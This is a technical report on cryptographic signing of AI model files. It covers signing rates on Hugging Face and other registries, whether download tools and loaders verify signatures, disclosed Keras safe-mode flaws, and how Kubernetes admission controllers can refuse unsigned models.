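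The same choice exists for models. The table assumes that the user checks the signature against the right identity.

| What goes wrong | Signature by the publisher | Signature by the hub |
|---|---|---|
| An insider alters the model before upload | Detects it if the publisher signed earlier | Does not detect it |
| A thief uploads a false model from the publisher's hub account | Detects it, unless the thief can also sign as the publisher | Does not detect it, because the hub signs the false model |
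| An intruder at the hub alters the model | Detects it | Detects it only if the intruder cannot use the hub's signing system |
| Someone alters the model after the download | Detects it | Detects it |
| A thief steals the publisher's signing key or login | Does not detect it | Does not detect a false model that the thief uploads |

A user who relies on the publisher's signature has to trust the publisher to protect its key or login. With Sigstore, the user also has to trust the login provider and the service that issues certificates. A user who relies on the hub's signature has to trust the hub's storage, its signing system and its account security.

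Some systems fall between publisher signing and hub signing. With Docker Content Trust, the publisher signed, but users had to trust that nobody had broken into the Notary service. In Kaggle's prototype, the hub signs, but the signature names the uploader. It looks like a publisher's signature but protects users mostly as a hub's signature does. Kaggle vouches for the uploader's identity, so a dishonest employee with enough access could sign a model in any user's name.

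Sigstore's public log reduces this danger if publishers monitor it. The log can also expose "split-view" attacks, in which an attacker gives one victim an altered model and everyone else the normal one, because the attacker would need a log entry for the altered model. Google argues that the log rules out these attacks, but it doesn't prevent them, and somebody would have to notice the entry to detect one.

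Signing by the hub is practical for a hub with millions of models because it can cover every new upload, including those from people who have never heard of model signing. Few of these publishers would set up signing on their own, so without the hub's signature their models would probably have none. A large developer whose models are attractive targets has more reason to sign them itself, and enough staff to do it.

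A model can also have both signatures, as in ralphbean's proposal. A company that downloads the model checks both, and its security team adds a third before copying the model into the company's own registry. When an application later loads the model, the company's servers check for approval from its security and quality teams. They no longer need to verify who the original developer was, because the security team has already done so.

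The proposal leaves some practical problems open. A hub has to decide which uploaded files its signature should cover. If the developer's signature also covers accompanying documents, such as a signed record of how the model was built, a company that removes one of them from its copy has to remove the developer's signature too, because it would no longer match.

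## How many downloaded models are signed?

There seems to be no published count of how many downloaded models are signed. The closest figure comes from Schorlemmer and colleagues, who counted signed commits on Hugging Face up to the end of 2023. In 2023, publishers signed about 0.06% of commits. This figure is old and covers commits rather than models. The study also tested what makes publishers sign.

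### Signed commits in 2023

The researchers listed 559,517 models on Hugging Face. To follow changes over time, they kept only models with at least five commits between 2015 and 2023. They also dropped gated models, which people can download only after meeting a condition such as accepting terms of use. Gated models were only 0.9% of the list, but some are popular, so they may make up a larger share of downloads. The researchers copied the remaining 128,338 repositories with their full histories and used Hugging Face's "verified" marks to judge the signatures.

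About 100,000 of these models had commits in 2023, for a total of 2.02 million commits. Publishers had signed 1,240 of those commits (0.06%). Only 296 of the signatures were valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits. The study could not establish why the others were invalid.

At most about 0.3% of the models active that year received a validly signed commit, assuming each of the 296 commits belonged to a different model. The true share is probably lower, because people who sign one commit often sign others in the same repository.

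The study made the same measurements in three other registries. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it.

| Registry | What publishers sign | Signed in 2023 | Valid, among those signed | Validly signed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Docker Hub | Versions of container images | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI (Python) | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
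| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.06% | 23.9% | 0.015% |

The rows are not fully comparable. A Java publisher signs a finished release, while a Hugging Face user has to sign every edit, including corrections to the README. PyPI stopped supporting signatures in May of the year its figure covers. The researchers also counted a signature as a failure if its key had expired by the time they looked, even if the key was valid when the publisher used it. Expired keys account for 15% of Maven's signatures in 2023.

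All these data predate OMS by more than a year. Repeating the study today would still miss OMS signatures, because a model.sig file can be added in an unsigned commit.

### What changed the signing rate

Schorlemmer and colleagues compared the four registries in a quasi-experiment, a study that looks for causes without randomly assigning people to groups. They assumed that publishers behave similarly across registries except where rules and tools differ. They acknowledge that this is doubtful for Hugging Face, where many publishers are researchers with little incentive to follow secure practices. They also left Hugging Face out of their before-and-after tests because it had so few signatures. Their findings about mandates and attacks therefore come from ordinary software and may not apply to models.

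Requiring signatures had the largest effect. Maven Central has required PGP signatures since 2005, and nearly all its files are signed. PyPI supported PGP signatures but did not require them. In March 2018, it removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell. The test that detected this drop also found a small but statistically significant change on Docker Hub, which had no obvious connection to PyPI's decision, so a significant result in this test is weak evidence by itself.

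Newer data on Maven strengthen the case for mandates. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined packages from five registries and found the required PGP signatures on 99% of the Maven packages. Only 0.1% of Maven releases also had a Sigstore signature, which is optional. Both figures describe the same registry, so the gap can't be due to Java programmers being more careful than others. Part of the gap may exist because publishers who have already signed a release have less reason to sign it again.

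Dedicated signing tools improved the quality of signatures but did not increase their number. Docker's signing tool produced no invalid signatures, but publishers used it for only 1.0% of image versions in 2023. Signing on Docker Hub rose from early 2020, a few months after the site began to show more information about each image. The rise didn't last, and the 2023 rate was below the 2.5% average since 2015.

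This result may apply only to optional tools. In November 2024, PyPI introduced attestations, which are signed records of how a file was published. According to PyPI (2024), publishers get them automatically if they upload through its standard GitHub workflow with trusted publishing. By September 2026, 40% of the PyPI packages in Santos-Grueiro's samples had an attestation on at least one release. The share of all PyPI files with attestations must be lower, because the samples favor packages with regular releases and one attested release is enough to count. Even so, a rise from 0.2% to anything near 40% suggests that automatic signing works much better than an optional tool.

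Publicized attacks had no clear effect on signing. The study covered the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which attackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used software, and a break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019. The break-in forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but it did not noticeably increase signing even on Docker Hub. Some p-values (0.021) came close to the study's strict significance threshold of 0.01, so it is safer to conclude that the attacks had no large effect than that they had none.

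The study's last test was whether publishers continue to sign after they have signed once. It compared the chance that any file, image version or commit has a signature with the chance when an earlier one from the same package has one:

- On PyPI, the chance rises from 1.25% to 42.6%, or 34 times.
- On Docker Hub, it rises from 2.47% to 88.3%, or 36 times.
- On Hugging Face, it rises from 0.07% to 15.1%, or more than 200 times.
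- On Maven Central, it rises only from 94% to 96%, because nearly everyone signs anyway.

The researchers put the increase outside Maven at about 40 times, which fits PyPI and Docker Hub but is too low for Hugging Face. They conclude that getting started is a major barrier. But the data do not show that persuading an indifferent publisher to sign once would lead them to keep signing, because publishers who care about security would sign early and continue even if starting were easy. On Hugging Face, publishers left about 85% of commits unsigned after their first signature.

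### Why a new count of commits could mislead

A repeat of the 2023 count would probably find many more signed commits, even if no publisher had created a key since then. The "verified" marks on later README edits suggest that Hugging Face now signs browser edits itself. It can't have signed many of them in 2023, because those edits alone would have produced far more than 1,240 signatures.

Counts of signed commits on GitHub include many signatures made by GitHub itself. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) searched 5.87 billion public commits and found signatures on 17.6% of them, but only 0.74% of authors had signed with a key that seemed to be their own. Another 50.3% appeared only on commits signed with a shared key, mostly the one GitHub uses for edits made on its website. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on a third of all commits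 in popular repositories, but on only 9.65% of those pushed by actual users. A new study of Hugging Face would also need to separate the hub's signatures from the publishers'.

### Indirect evidence since 2025

There seems to be no count of the model.sig files on Hugging Face or of the models signed in Kaggle's prototype. Three other numbers give a rough idea of how much people use model signing.

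The first measure is downloads of the model-signing library, which IBM and NVIDIA both tell users to install. DepScope's *model-signing*, an undated page in an independent index of software packages, showed 1,584 downloads a week. Pepy.tech's *huggingface-hub* showed 256 million downloads in 30 days for the library that fetches models from Hugging Face, nearly 38,000 times as many over the same length of time. Pepy.tech's *transformers* showed about 150 million in 30 days for the loading library Transformers, or 22,000 times as many as for model-signing.

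These software download counts can't be converted into a number of signed models. Automated systems that reinstall the same packages every day account for many of the downloads, one copy of model-signing can sign or check thousands of models, and some people use Red Hat's build or another compatible program. However, the counts make it unlikely that many people follow IBM's or NVIDIA's instructions by hand.

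Sigstore's public log is another possible source, since anyone could search it for a known signer, such as IBM's Granite account. But the search would miss NVIDIA's signatures and any others made with the alternatives that OpenSSF (2025) lists, such as plain keys or a company's private copy of Sigstore. Counting entries could also overstate the number of models, because a publisher who corrects a README and signs again creates a second entry for the same model.

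The third number is the size of NVIDIA's catalog. NVIDIA says it signs every model it publishes there, so that would be a fair estimate of how many models it has signed, but there seems to be no official figure. *NVIDIA NGC Catalog*, an unofficial summary from April 2026, refers to "hundreds" of models, including some from partners.

Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Even if 1,000 of them had a valid OMS signature, a guess that may be too high, that would be about one in 2,900.

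### Share of models and share of downloads

A tiny share of models could still account for a large share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analyzes Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and shows how unevenly downloads are spread across models. The table below is based on its figures for 1.88 million models.

| Group | Share of models | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
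| 2,875 models that reached the top 200 in at least one week | 0.15% | 49.6% |
| About 848,000 other models with at least 200 downloads | 45% | 48.0% |
| About 1.03 million models with fewer than 200 downloads | 55% | 2.4% |

If only the publishers in the first row signed their models, half of all downloads would be of signed models, even though almost every model on the hub would be unsigned. If only the publishers in the last row signed, most models would be signed, but they would account for hardly any downloads.

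Downloads may now be even more concentrated. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a secondhand summary of the hub's own mid-year figures, reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the second row alone has nearly half the downloads. The difference may come from how downloads are counted, because *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts at most one download of each model per user per day, which reduces the weight of automated systems.

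The models that people download most are often not the ones in the news. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models, of which the most downloaded was a classifier from the publisher Falconsai that detects explicit images. The AI Wire reports that no model from 2026 had reached the top 25 by August. IBM began signing models only in October 2025, with new releases. If other publishers also sign only their new models, the signed share of downloads will lag well behind the signed share of new releases. Publishers could sign their older models too, since a detached signature leaves the model's files unchanged.

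The download records also give a rough upper limit on the share of downloads that IBM's signatures could cover. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the tenth most-downloaded publisher had 2.2% of downloads, and IBM was not in the top ten. If that still holds, signing every Granite model on Hugging Face would cover less than 2.2% of downloads of recent models. The top publisher, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%. It mainly shares converted copies of other developers' models, which those developers' own signatures would not cover.

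### How to make a proper count

A count weighted by downloads would not need to examine all 2.9 million models. It could work like this:

1. List the most-downloaded repositories, perhaps 1,000, with their download counts and the current commit of each. Publish the list, because rankings change. Liu and Tsai did this for their August 2026 survey of 200 repositories of quantized models, and also released a script so that others can repeat the audit.
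2. Look for a signature in each repository. Searching only for model.sig would miss files with other names, such as NVIDIA's result.sigstore. Some publishers may also keep signatures on another site.
3. Find the expected signer identity somewhere outside the repository, ideally on the publisher's own website.
4. Verify the signature against that identity, and compare the checksums in the manifest with the files.
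5. Add up the downloads of the models that pass, and divide by the downloads of all the models on the list.

The 1,000 popular models in step 4 could take up many terabytes, but a script may not need to download the large files. Git keeps a small placeholder for each one, which contains the file's checksum. If the manifest uses the same type of checksum, the script can compare the two and download only the small files.

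In symbols, let $d_i$ be the number of downloads of model $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if its signature passes and 0 if it doesn't. The signed share of downloads is then

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i d_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

while the signed share of models is the plain average of $s_i$. Suppose a list has three models with 900,000, 90,000 and 10,000 downloads, and only the two smaller ones are signed. Two thirds of the models are signed, but only 10% of the downloads.

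The count should also include separate totals for signatures that fail verification and for valid signatures from an unexpected signer. In the 2023 data, counting every signature on Hugging Face, valid or not, would have given a result four times too high.

The choice of download figures would affect the result too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for serving models, whose automated tests keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model that few people use. To limit such effects, its main analysis counts a download only if the model is less than a year old. That makes sense for measuring popularity, but in a count of signatures it would remove many models older than OMS and so probably raise the signed share. Automated downloads are also a security risk, because an altered model could compromise a test server as easily as a laptop. The main result should therefore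 include all downloads, with the figure for recent models beside it.

Download counts also apply to a whole repository, while a signature covers one version of its files. Downloads of an older, unsigned version would still count as downloads of a signed model, so even a careful count would be slightly too high.

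## Do download tools and loading libraries check signatures?

Hugging Face's download library, huggingface_hub, does not check model signatures. There is no sign that Transformers, the popular loading library that depends on it, does either. Judging by Maruseac's remarks, probably none of the large machine-learning frameworks checked signatures as of July 2026. It is unclear whether Ollama or LM Studio checks them. Most of the checks these tools do make are of a file's size or format.

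### What happens when Transformers loads a model

With Transformers, one line of Python code can download a model and load it into memory. The line calls a function named from_pretrained and gives it the model's name. The following then happens:

1. The software asks the hub for a particular version of the model. Hugging Face lets the user specify a branch, a tag or a single commit. The default is "main", the branch that normally has the newest files.
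2. The hub replies with the ID of the commit and the size and checksum of the file.
3. The software looks for the file in the cache, a folder on the user's disk that holds earlier downloads. If the file is there, the software skips the next two steps.
4. It downloads the file and compares its size with the size from step 2. If they differ, the download fails with the message "Consistency check failed".
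5. It moves the file into the cache and names it after the checksum from step 2.
6. Transformers opens the file and reads it.

Transformers does this first for the configuration, which describes what kind of model to build, and then for the weights.

The size check in step 4 catches interrupted downloads but would miss a careful attack. Each number in the weights takes up a fixed amount of space, so an attacker can change millions of them without changing the file size.

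The software copies the file name in step 5 from the hub's reply, so the name doesn't prove that anybody checked the contents. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows a version from before 1.0, in which an ordinary download never computes the checksum of the file it received. Newer code works the same way. The release notes from September 2026, Hugging Face's *[v1.31.0] Custom labels for Sandboxes, More resilient downloads and more*, mention only a check of the file's size.

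Hugging Face's newer storage system, Xet, splits files into chunks that the user's machine puts back together. As of August 2026, Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires the receiving program to reject data of the wrong length but doesn't require it to compare hashes. The program could compare them, because it requests each file by a hash. It is unclear whether hf_xet, Hugging Face's own download program, does so.

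Files in the cache are checked even less. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, programs find a cached file by its commit ID and file name, without reading its contents. If the user requests an exact commit and the file is already cached, the software doesn't contact the hub. If the hub is unreachable, the software uses the last version it downloaded. This makes loading fast and lets people work offline, but an altered file in the cache will keep loading without warning.

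The download code computes a checksum in one situation, to avoid downloading the same file twice. If a user downloads to a folder they chose and a large file is already there with no record of its origin, the code compares the file's checksum with the hub's. If the checksums differ, the code replaces the file without reporting a possible attack.

The file's format matters in step 6. PyTorch, the framework that most Transformers models use, traditionally saves weights with pickle, a general Python format that can include instructions that run when someone opens the file. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, from_pretrained loads safetensors files instead if the model has them. These contain only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so it is hard to hide a program in one. However, a safetensors file can still contain altered weights, and the format doesn't show who published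 the file.

None of these steps involves model.sig, so IBM's signature on a Granite model has no effect when a user loads the model with from_pretrained. The function may not even download the signature, because it fetches only the files it needs to build the model.

### The hub's own commands

People can also download models with the `hf download` command, which uses the same code and has the same gaps. It can fetch a whole repository, including any `model.sig`, but does not verify the signature.

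A separate command, `hf cache verify`, checks files already on the user's disk. It gets a list of the model's files and checksums from the hub, computes the checksums of the local files, and reports any that differ. It works on the cache or on an ordinary folder, and the user can specify which commit to compare with. hanouticelina (2025), a contributor to the library, proposed the command in October 2025, and by June 2026 it was in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*.

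By default, `hf cache verify` only warns about missing or extra files. The reviewer of the proposal argued that people often download part of a repository on purpose. This default is convenient but less strict than model signing. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting `config.json` made the signature check fail, while `hf cache verify` would warn about the deletion but still report success unless the user had added a flag to treat missing files as errors.

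### What a checksum and a pinned revision can show

The `hf cache verify` command gets its checksums from the hub, which also supplied the files. An intruder who controls the hub can replace both, so a user who runs the command on a model altered this way will see "All checksums match".

The comparison still detects damaged downloads and later changes on the user's disk. It could also detect tampering on the separate servers that deliver large files, because the checksum comes from Hugging Face's main site. An ordinary download misses this tampering, even though the software already has the checksum needed to detect it.

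Some people download from a mirror, a copy of the hub at another address. The download code lets them set that address, and the mirror then supplies the files, sizes and checksums. A dishonest mirror operator could alter all three.

Users can also pin a revision by requesting one exact commit instead of "main". If an attacker with a stolen password later uploads a bad version, users who pinned an earlier commit will not get it. Pinning also protects them from the publisher's unannounced changes. A tag such as "v1.0" is weaker because someone with write access to the repository can move it to another commit.

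Pinning doesn't show who made the commit, and users who pin a malicious version will keep getting it. Pinning also relies on the hub to send the right files, because the download code sends the commit ID to the hub and accepts the size and checksum in the reply without checking them against the ID. In principle, someone with the right ID could use it to check everything the hub sends, because git computes a commit's ID from the contents of the repository, including the checksums of large files.

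### Other download tools and loaders

PyTorch's torch.hub.load function downloads a repository from GitHub and runs the repository's code to build the model. Digregorio and colleagues found that the function makes no integrity checks and doesn't scan for malicious code. Users can load from any public repository, including those the PyTorch team has never listed.

PyTorch's other function, torch.load, reads a file that is already on the disk. Its main protection is the weights_only setting, which, when on, accepts only basic data types and blocks a pickle file from importing other code. The user then has to get the code for the model's structure separately, and that code can be malicious too.

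The Keras framework can save a complete model in one .keras file. Its safe mode, on by default, blocks custom Python code stored in the model.

The serving program vLLM downloads models with huggingface_hub, so users who run it directly probably get the same size check as Transformers users. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, stores its downloads in the same cache layout but has its own code, so the shared layout doesn't show which checks it makes. llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio are mostly used with GGUF, a format for quantized models that stores data instead of Python code.

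| Tool | Checksum | Pinned revision | Safe format | Signature | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, from_pretrained | Not in ordinary downloads; unclear for Xet | Optional | Prefers safetensors | No sign of a check | Size check, preference for safetensors |
| hf download | Not in ordinary downloads; unclear for Xet | Optional | Accepts any file | No | Size check |
| hf cache verify | Yes, with the hub's values | Optional | Accepts any file | No | Nothing; the user has to run it |
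| torch.hub.load | No | Unclear | No; runs code from the repository | No | Nothing |
| torch.load | No sign of a check | Does not apply | Restricted pickle if weights_only is on | No sign of a check | Depends on the PyTorch version |
| Keras, load_model | No sign of a check | Does not apply | .keras with safe mode | No sign of a check | Safe mode |
| vLLM | Probably the same as Transformers | Unclear | Unclear | No sign of a check | Probably the size check |
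| llama.cpp | Unclear | Unclear | GGUF | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ollama | Listed in its manifest | Unclear | Mostly GGUF | Unclear | Unclear |
| LM Studio | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly GGUF | Unclear | Unclear |

It is also unclear whether anyone has formally asked the developers of these loaders to add signature checks.

### How well do the existing protections work?

Digregorio and colleagues studied five frameworks and five hubs in 2025. They assumed that an attacker publishes a malicious model or sends it to the victim in order to run a program on the victim's computer. They cite earlier research that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months.

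The researchers concluded that most frameworks and hubs address the problem only partly or not at all, and often leave it to the user. Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face had documented security measures of its own. The researchers also found six flaws in Keras and Skops (a library for saving models made with the scikit-learn framework), two tools advertised as safer ways to load models. All six let a model file run an attacker's program.

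Three of the flaws were in Keras:

- A .keras file contains a config.json that lists the model's layers. The researchers listed a Python function for running system commands as if it were a layer, and Keras ran it during loading, even in safe mode. Version 3.9 restricted which code a model can refer to.
- The researchers got around this restriction with a model that used Keras's own internal functions to turn safe mode off.
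- Keras ignored the safe mode setting when it loaded files in an older format, HDF5, and did not warn the user. The developers fixed this in version 3.11.3.

Google's security team, which handled the reports, had at first declined to fix the last flaw. It told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection and compared loading untrusted models to "running untrusted code".

The researchers also tested Hugging Face's scanners by uploading their attacks, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labeled two of the Skops attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the Skops format. It also labeled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe". One scanner detected a malicious pickle file under some file names but missed the same file when its name ended in .skops, .keras or .json.

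To find out how people understand these protections, the researchers surveyed 53 practitioners who had shared or loaded models. Participants read short code snippets and rated how comfortable they would be running them. With Keras's safe mode off, the average rating was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 participants worried that the model could run arbitrary code. With safe mode on, the average rose to 7.8, and only 8 had this worry. PyTorch's weights_only setting had a smaller effect, raising the average from 5.9 to 7.0. Thirty-nine participants said they would feel more comfortable with a model from a hub that scans its files.

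The survey was small, and the researchers recruited people through social media and direct contact, so the exact numbers may not apply to practitioners in general. But the effect of safe mode was large. If the word "safe" reassures people this much, a "signed" label could mislead them into believing that somebody has inspected the model for malicious code.

The study did not test signatures. A signature check could have stopped some of these attacks, for example if an attacker altered a trusted publisher's config.json. But it would have helped only users who specify which signers they accept.

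Even if a loader added signature checks, many users might not get them for years. After Keras 3.9 came out with its security fix, people still downloaded 2.x versions from 2023 more often than most of the newer 3.x versions.

### Where a signature check would go

A loader should check the signature before it opens any of the model's files. In the first Keras flaw, the malicious command was in config.json, and Keras ran it while building the model. A signature check that covered only the weights, or that ran after Keras had loaded the configuration, would not have stopped it.

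This is awkward for Transformers because it reads the configuration before it fetches the weights. It could download everything first and then check the whole folder. It could also use the separate checksums in an OMS manifest:

1. The loader downloads model.sig before any other file.
2. It verifies the signature on the manifest against the signer that the user expects.
3. When a file arrives, the loader computes its checksum and compares it with the one in the manifest.
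4. It opens the file only if they match.

This order lets the loader read the configuration early without using an unchecked file. It also suits from_pretrained, which often doesn't download files such as the README. The loader would still have to reject a model if the manifest omits a file it needs.

Hugging Face could put the check in huggingface_hub instead. This would cover Transformers, vLLM and other programs that use the library for downloads. But it would not cover models that people copy from a colleague or an internal server, because those never pass through the download code.

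A signature check at download also misses any later change to the file. If a malicious program on the same computer alters the cached weights after the check succeeds, the software that loads the model still finds a file with the right name and uses it. Security researchers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use.

The shared cache could let even a program that checks signatures use an unchecked model. If another program had downloaded the model to the cache without checking its signature, a program that checks only new downloads would find the files there and skip both the download and the check.

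Checking at every load shortens the gap between checking a file and using it from days to seconds or minutes. The check takes time, but researchers have built prototypes that do it quickly. Some gap may remain, because a loader that reads a file once for the checksum and again for the weights could get different data the second time. The safest method is to compute the checksum from the same data that goes into the model. Otherwise, the files have to be on read-only storage, as in Maruseac's alternative.

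The same problem came up in the review of `hf cache verify`. In the first version, hanouticelina handled the case where someone deletes or replaces a file just before the command reads it. The reviewer recommended removing this code, reasoning that a person who runs the command won't be changing the files at the same time. That assumption is reasonable for finding damaged downloads, but not for defending against attackers, who may change the files while the command runs.

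### Do users check signatures by hand?

Nobody seems to have measured how often users verify model signatures themselves. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed how comfortable people were with certain settings and hubs, but not whether they checked signatures. The review of hf cache verify mentions an earlier request for a way to verify local files, so at least one person wanted to check downloads by hand, though with checksums rather than signatures.

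The low download numbers for the model-signing library suggest that few people check model signatures, but a company's checks on an internal server would leave no public record. Sigstore's log can't show how often people check either, because it records when someone signs a model but not when someone verifies the signature.

NVIDIA may have better data on how many customers try to check signatures. Its customers download a model's signature with a separate command, which they have little reason to run unless they plan to check it. NVIDIA could therefore make a rough estimate by comparing signature downloads with model downloads. IBM would learn less from this comparison, because anyone who copies a whole Granite repository gets model.sig automatically.

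Some companies with strict security rules probably do check signatures, but they have little reason to announce it, so the lack of such figures does not show that nobody checks.

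## Do serving platforms refuse unsigned models?

A Kubernetes cluster can refuse to start a model server when the model lacks a valid signature, but only if the customer sets this up. NVIDIA's NIM and Triton, KServe, vLLM and Red Hat OpenShift AI seem to run unsigned models by default. Companies that package their models as container images can check signatures with the tools they already use for other images. The main tool for checking models in ordinary storage is still a preview.

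Few companies seem to sign AI models or verify their signatures. In the description of a June conference talk, *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, Ayushi and Sharma (2026) say that people sign and verify container images but "almost never" AI models. They give no figures, but both are engineers at Red Hat, which makes tools for these checks.

### How a cluster applies a signature rule

Kubernetes starts software in pods, groups of one or more containers that run together. To run a model server, someone sends the cluster a description of a pod, which lists the images and storage it needs. A program called an admission controller can read this description and reject it. Kyverno, an open-source admission controller, works like this, according to DevOpsCube's *Container Image Signing and Attestations in Kubernetes (Complete Guide)*:

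1. The cluster's administrator writes a rule and gives Kyverno the public key of a trusted signer.
2. Someone asks the cluster to start a pod.
3. Kyverno intercepts the request and checks the image's signature against the key.
4. If the signature is valid, the pod starts. Otherwise, Kyverno blocks it.

Sigstore has its own admission controller, the policy controller. By default, it checks only namespaces (named sections of a cluster) that have opted in with a label, as Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* explains. An administrator can instead make it check every namespace except those with an opt-out label. That is safer, because a forgotten label then leads to an extra check instead of a missing one.

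A rule can also miss some of a pod's containers. In an example for Kubewarden, another admission controller, SUSE first writes a rule for the main containers and then has to extend it to the init containers, which run first. Omitting init containers would be a serious gap for model servers, because an init container often fetches the model and could alter it.

The administrator also has to know which signers to trust. The Kubernetes project has signed its own images since version 1.24, but the signature shows only that an image went through the official release process. To check how an image was built, users need to know, for every project they use, who builds the image, which identity signs the build record and which source repository the image comes from. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) acknowledges that few people do this in practice.

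Verifying models takes similar work. A cluster that runs both Granite and Nemotron needs IBM's account and login provider for Granite and NVIDIA's certificate for Nemotron. If the company running the cluster has its security team add a signature to each model on arrival, as ralphbean proposes, the cluster has to trust only the company's key.

### Models packaged as images

An admission controller can check a model in a signed OCI image like any other image, before the pod starts and without reading the weights.

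Red Hat says in *Predictable AI announcing January and February validated model batches* (2026) that it signs its packaged models, called ModelCars, as it builds them and keeps the signatures in its registry. The batches include packages of models from Mistral, Microsoft and Alibaba, so signing isn't limited to Granite. Red Hat also supports signature checking on OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes. Its *New features and enhancements* describes how customers can install Sigstore's policy controller there and admit only workloads that comply with their image rules.

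Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, shows such a rule at work in a test cluster that has no connection to the internet. The pods there get their models from image volumes, a Kubernetes feature that attaches the files in an image to a pod as a folder. Mikhalev's Kyverno rule sets four conditions for each attached model image:

- It comes from the cluster's internal registry, and the pod identifies it by checksum. A label such as "latest" would not be enough.
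- It has a signature made with the administrator's key.
- It has a bill of materials, a list of what the model contains, signed with the same key.
- The bill of materials gives the model's license as Apache 2.0 or MIT.

One of the test pods, model-unsigned, requests an unsigned model image. Kyverno intercepts the request and counts the image's valid signatures from the administrator's key. The rule requires at least one, and the image has none. Kyverno therefore rejects the pod with the failed condition, "model weights are signed with the operator's key", and the model server never starts.

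Each test run has one pod that the cluster should admit and six that it should refuse. The table gives four results from the run of 18 October 2026.

| Test pod | Decision | Failed condition |
|---|---|---|
| model-signed | Admitted | None |
| model-unsigned | Refused | Signature with the administrator's key |
| model-stranger | Refused | Signature with the administrator's key |
| model-nobom | Refused | Signed bill of materials |

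The cluster also refused a model with the right signature because its bill of materials listed the license as GPL version 3. If the cluster had checked only the signature, it would have admitted that model and anything else the administrator signed by mistake.

Mikhalev repeats the tests daily and after every change, which is sensible because a rule that has stopped working looks the same as a working rule when there are no violations. The cluster is a reference design for others to copy, so it shows that existing tools can enforce model signatures, but not that companies use them this way.

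### Models on a storage volume

An admission controller reads only the pod's description, so it can't check a model in a storage bucket or on a shared disk. Something else has to open the model files and check the signature.

Sigstore's model validation operator does this with an added container. (In Kubernetes, an operator is a program that automates an administrator's work.) Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* gives the procedure:

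1. Someone signs the model with the model-signing tool and puts it, with its signature, on a storage volume that the cluster can reach.
2. The administrator creates a rule with the location of the model, the location of the signature and the expected signer. For a Sigstore signature, this means an account and its login provider.
3. Whoever deploys the model server adds a certain label to the pod.
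4. When the cluster receives the pod's description, the operator finds the label and adds an init container to the pod.
5. The init container verifies the model. If the check succeeds, the model server starts. If it fails, the init container stops with an error and the server does not start.

A missing signature should also make step 5 fail.

The developer font points out in *Evaluate admission controller design for Kubernetes verification of models* that this differs from a true admission check. The cluster first accepts the pod, which then fails to start. The unverified model doesn't run either way, but the person who deployed it may see a success message first and learn of the problem only from the pod's status. The pod may also occupy an expensive GPU while the init container reads a large model.

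The label in step 3 is a bigger weakness. The operator ignores pods without it, so anyone allowed to create pods can avoid the check by leaving it out. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until the cluster next creates that pod. An administrator could prevent this bypass with an admission rule that rejects unlabeled model servers. Ayushi and Sharma's talk describes a similar setup in which the operator verifies models and Kyverno blocks workloads that refer to unsigned ones.

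Sigstore's announcement, written when the operator was at version 1.0.1, describes two more limits. Each namespace can have only one rule. Since a rule specifies one model location and one signer, a team with models from both IBM and NVIDIA would have to put them in separate namespaces or re-sign them all with one key. The operator also works only with mounted volumes. If another init container downloads the model when the pod starts, the operator's check is useful only if it runs after the download.

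Sigstore called this version an early proof of concept and "alpha" software. The project plans to verify models in OCI registries without downloading them in full and to support cluster-wide rules. The Sigstore roadmap for April 2025 through 2026 and beyond says Kubernetes has no standard method for validating models. It leaves open whether the operator will stay separate or become part of the policy controller.

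Red Hat includes the operator in its signing product, Trusted Artifact Signer. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:50911* (2026), dated 5 August, announced an update for OpenShift versions 4.16 to 4.22, still as a "Tech Preview", which the company does not recommend for production, according to its *Technology previews*. The policy controller for images, however, became generally available in version 1.4, according to Red Hat's *Introduction* to that release. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:8437* (2026), dated 16 April, announced general availability for the company's command-line tool for signing and verifying models, so customers can get full support for checking a model by hand but not for having the cluster check it.

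There seem to be no public accounts of companies using the operator in production. The August notice says that platform engineers and security teams use it, but it names no customers.

### What each platform leaves to the customer

With NVIDIA's NIM, customers have to verify model signatures by hand, but they can set up a cluster to require a signed image of the server software. NVIDIA signs all the container images it publishes in NGC, and customers can check those signatures with standard tools.

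Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose model server, loads models from a folder or storage bucket that the customer fills. NVIDIA's image signatures cover Triton itself if the customer gets it from NGC. There is no sign that Triton checks signatures on the models it loads.

KServe fetches models with an init container called the storage initializer, as Minimus' *kserve-storage-initializer* describes. Kliukovkin has proposed verifying signatures there. Until KServe adopts something like that, customers could write their own initializer to run the check. *KServe Custom Storage Initializer Problem with Models Registered on MinIO*, by MattiaSarti, describes a custom initializer set up for a different purpose, to find models through a separate model registry.

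The packaging tool KitOps has a ready-made init container that downloads a packaged model from an OCI registry and unpacks it for the server. The container can also verify the package's signature with Cosign, but KitOps' *Deploying a ModelKit to Kubernetes with the Kit Init Container* lists this step as optional.

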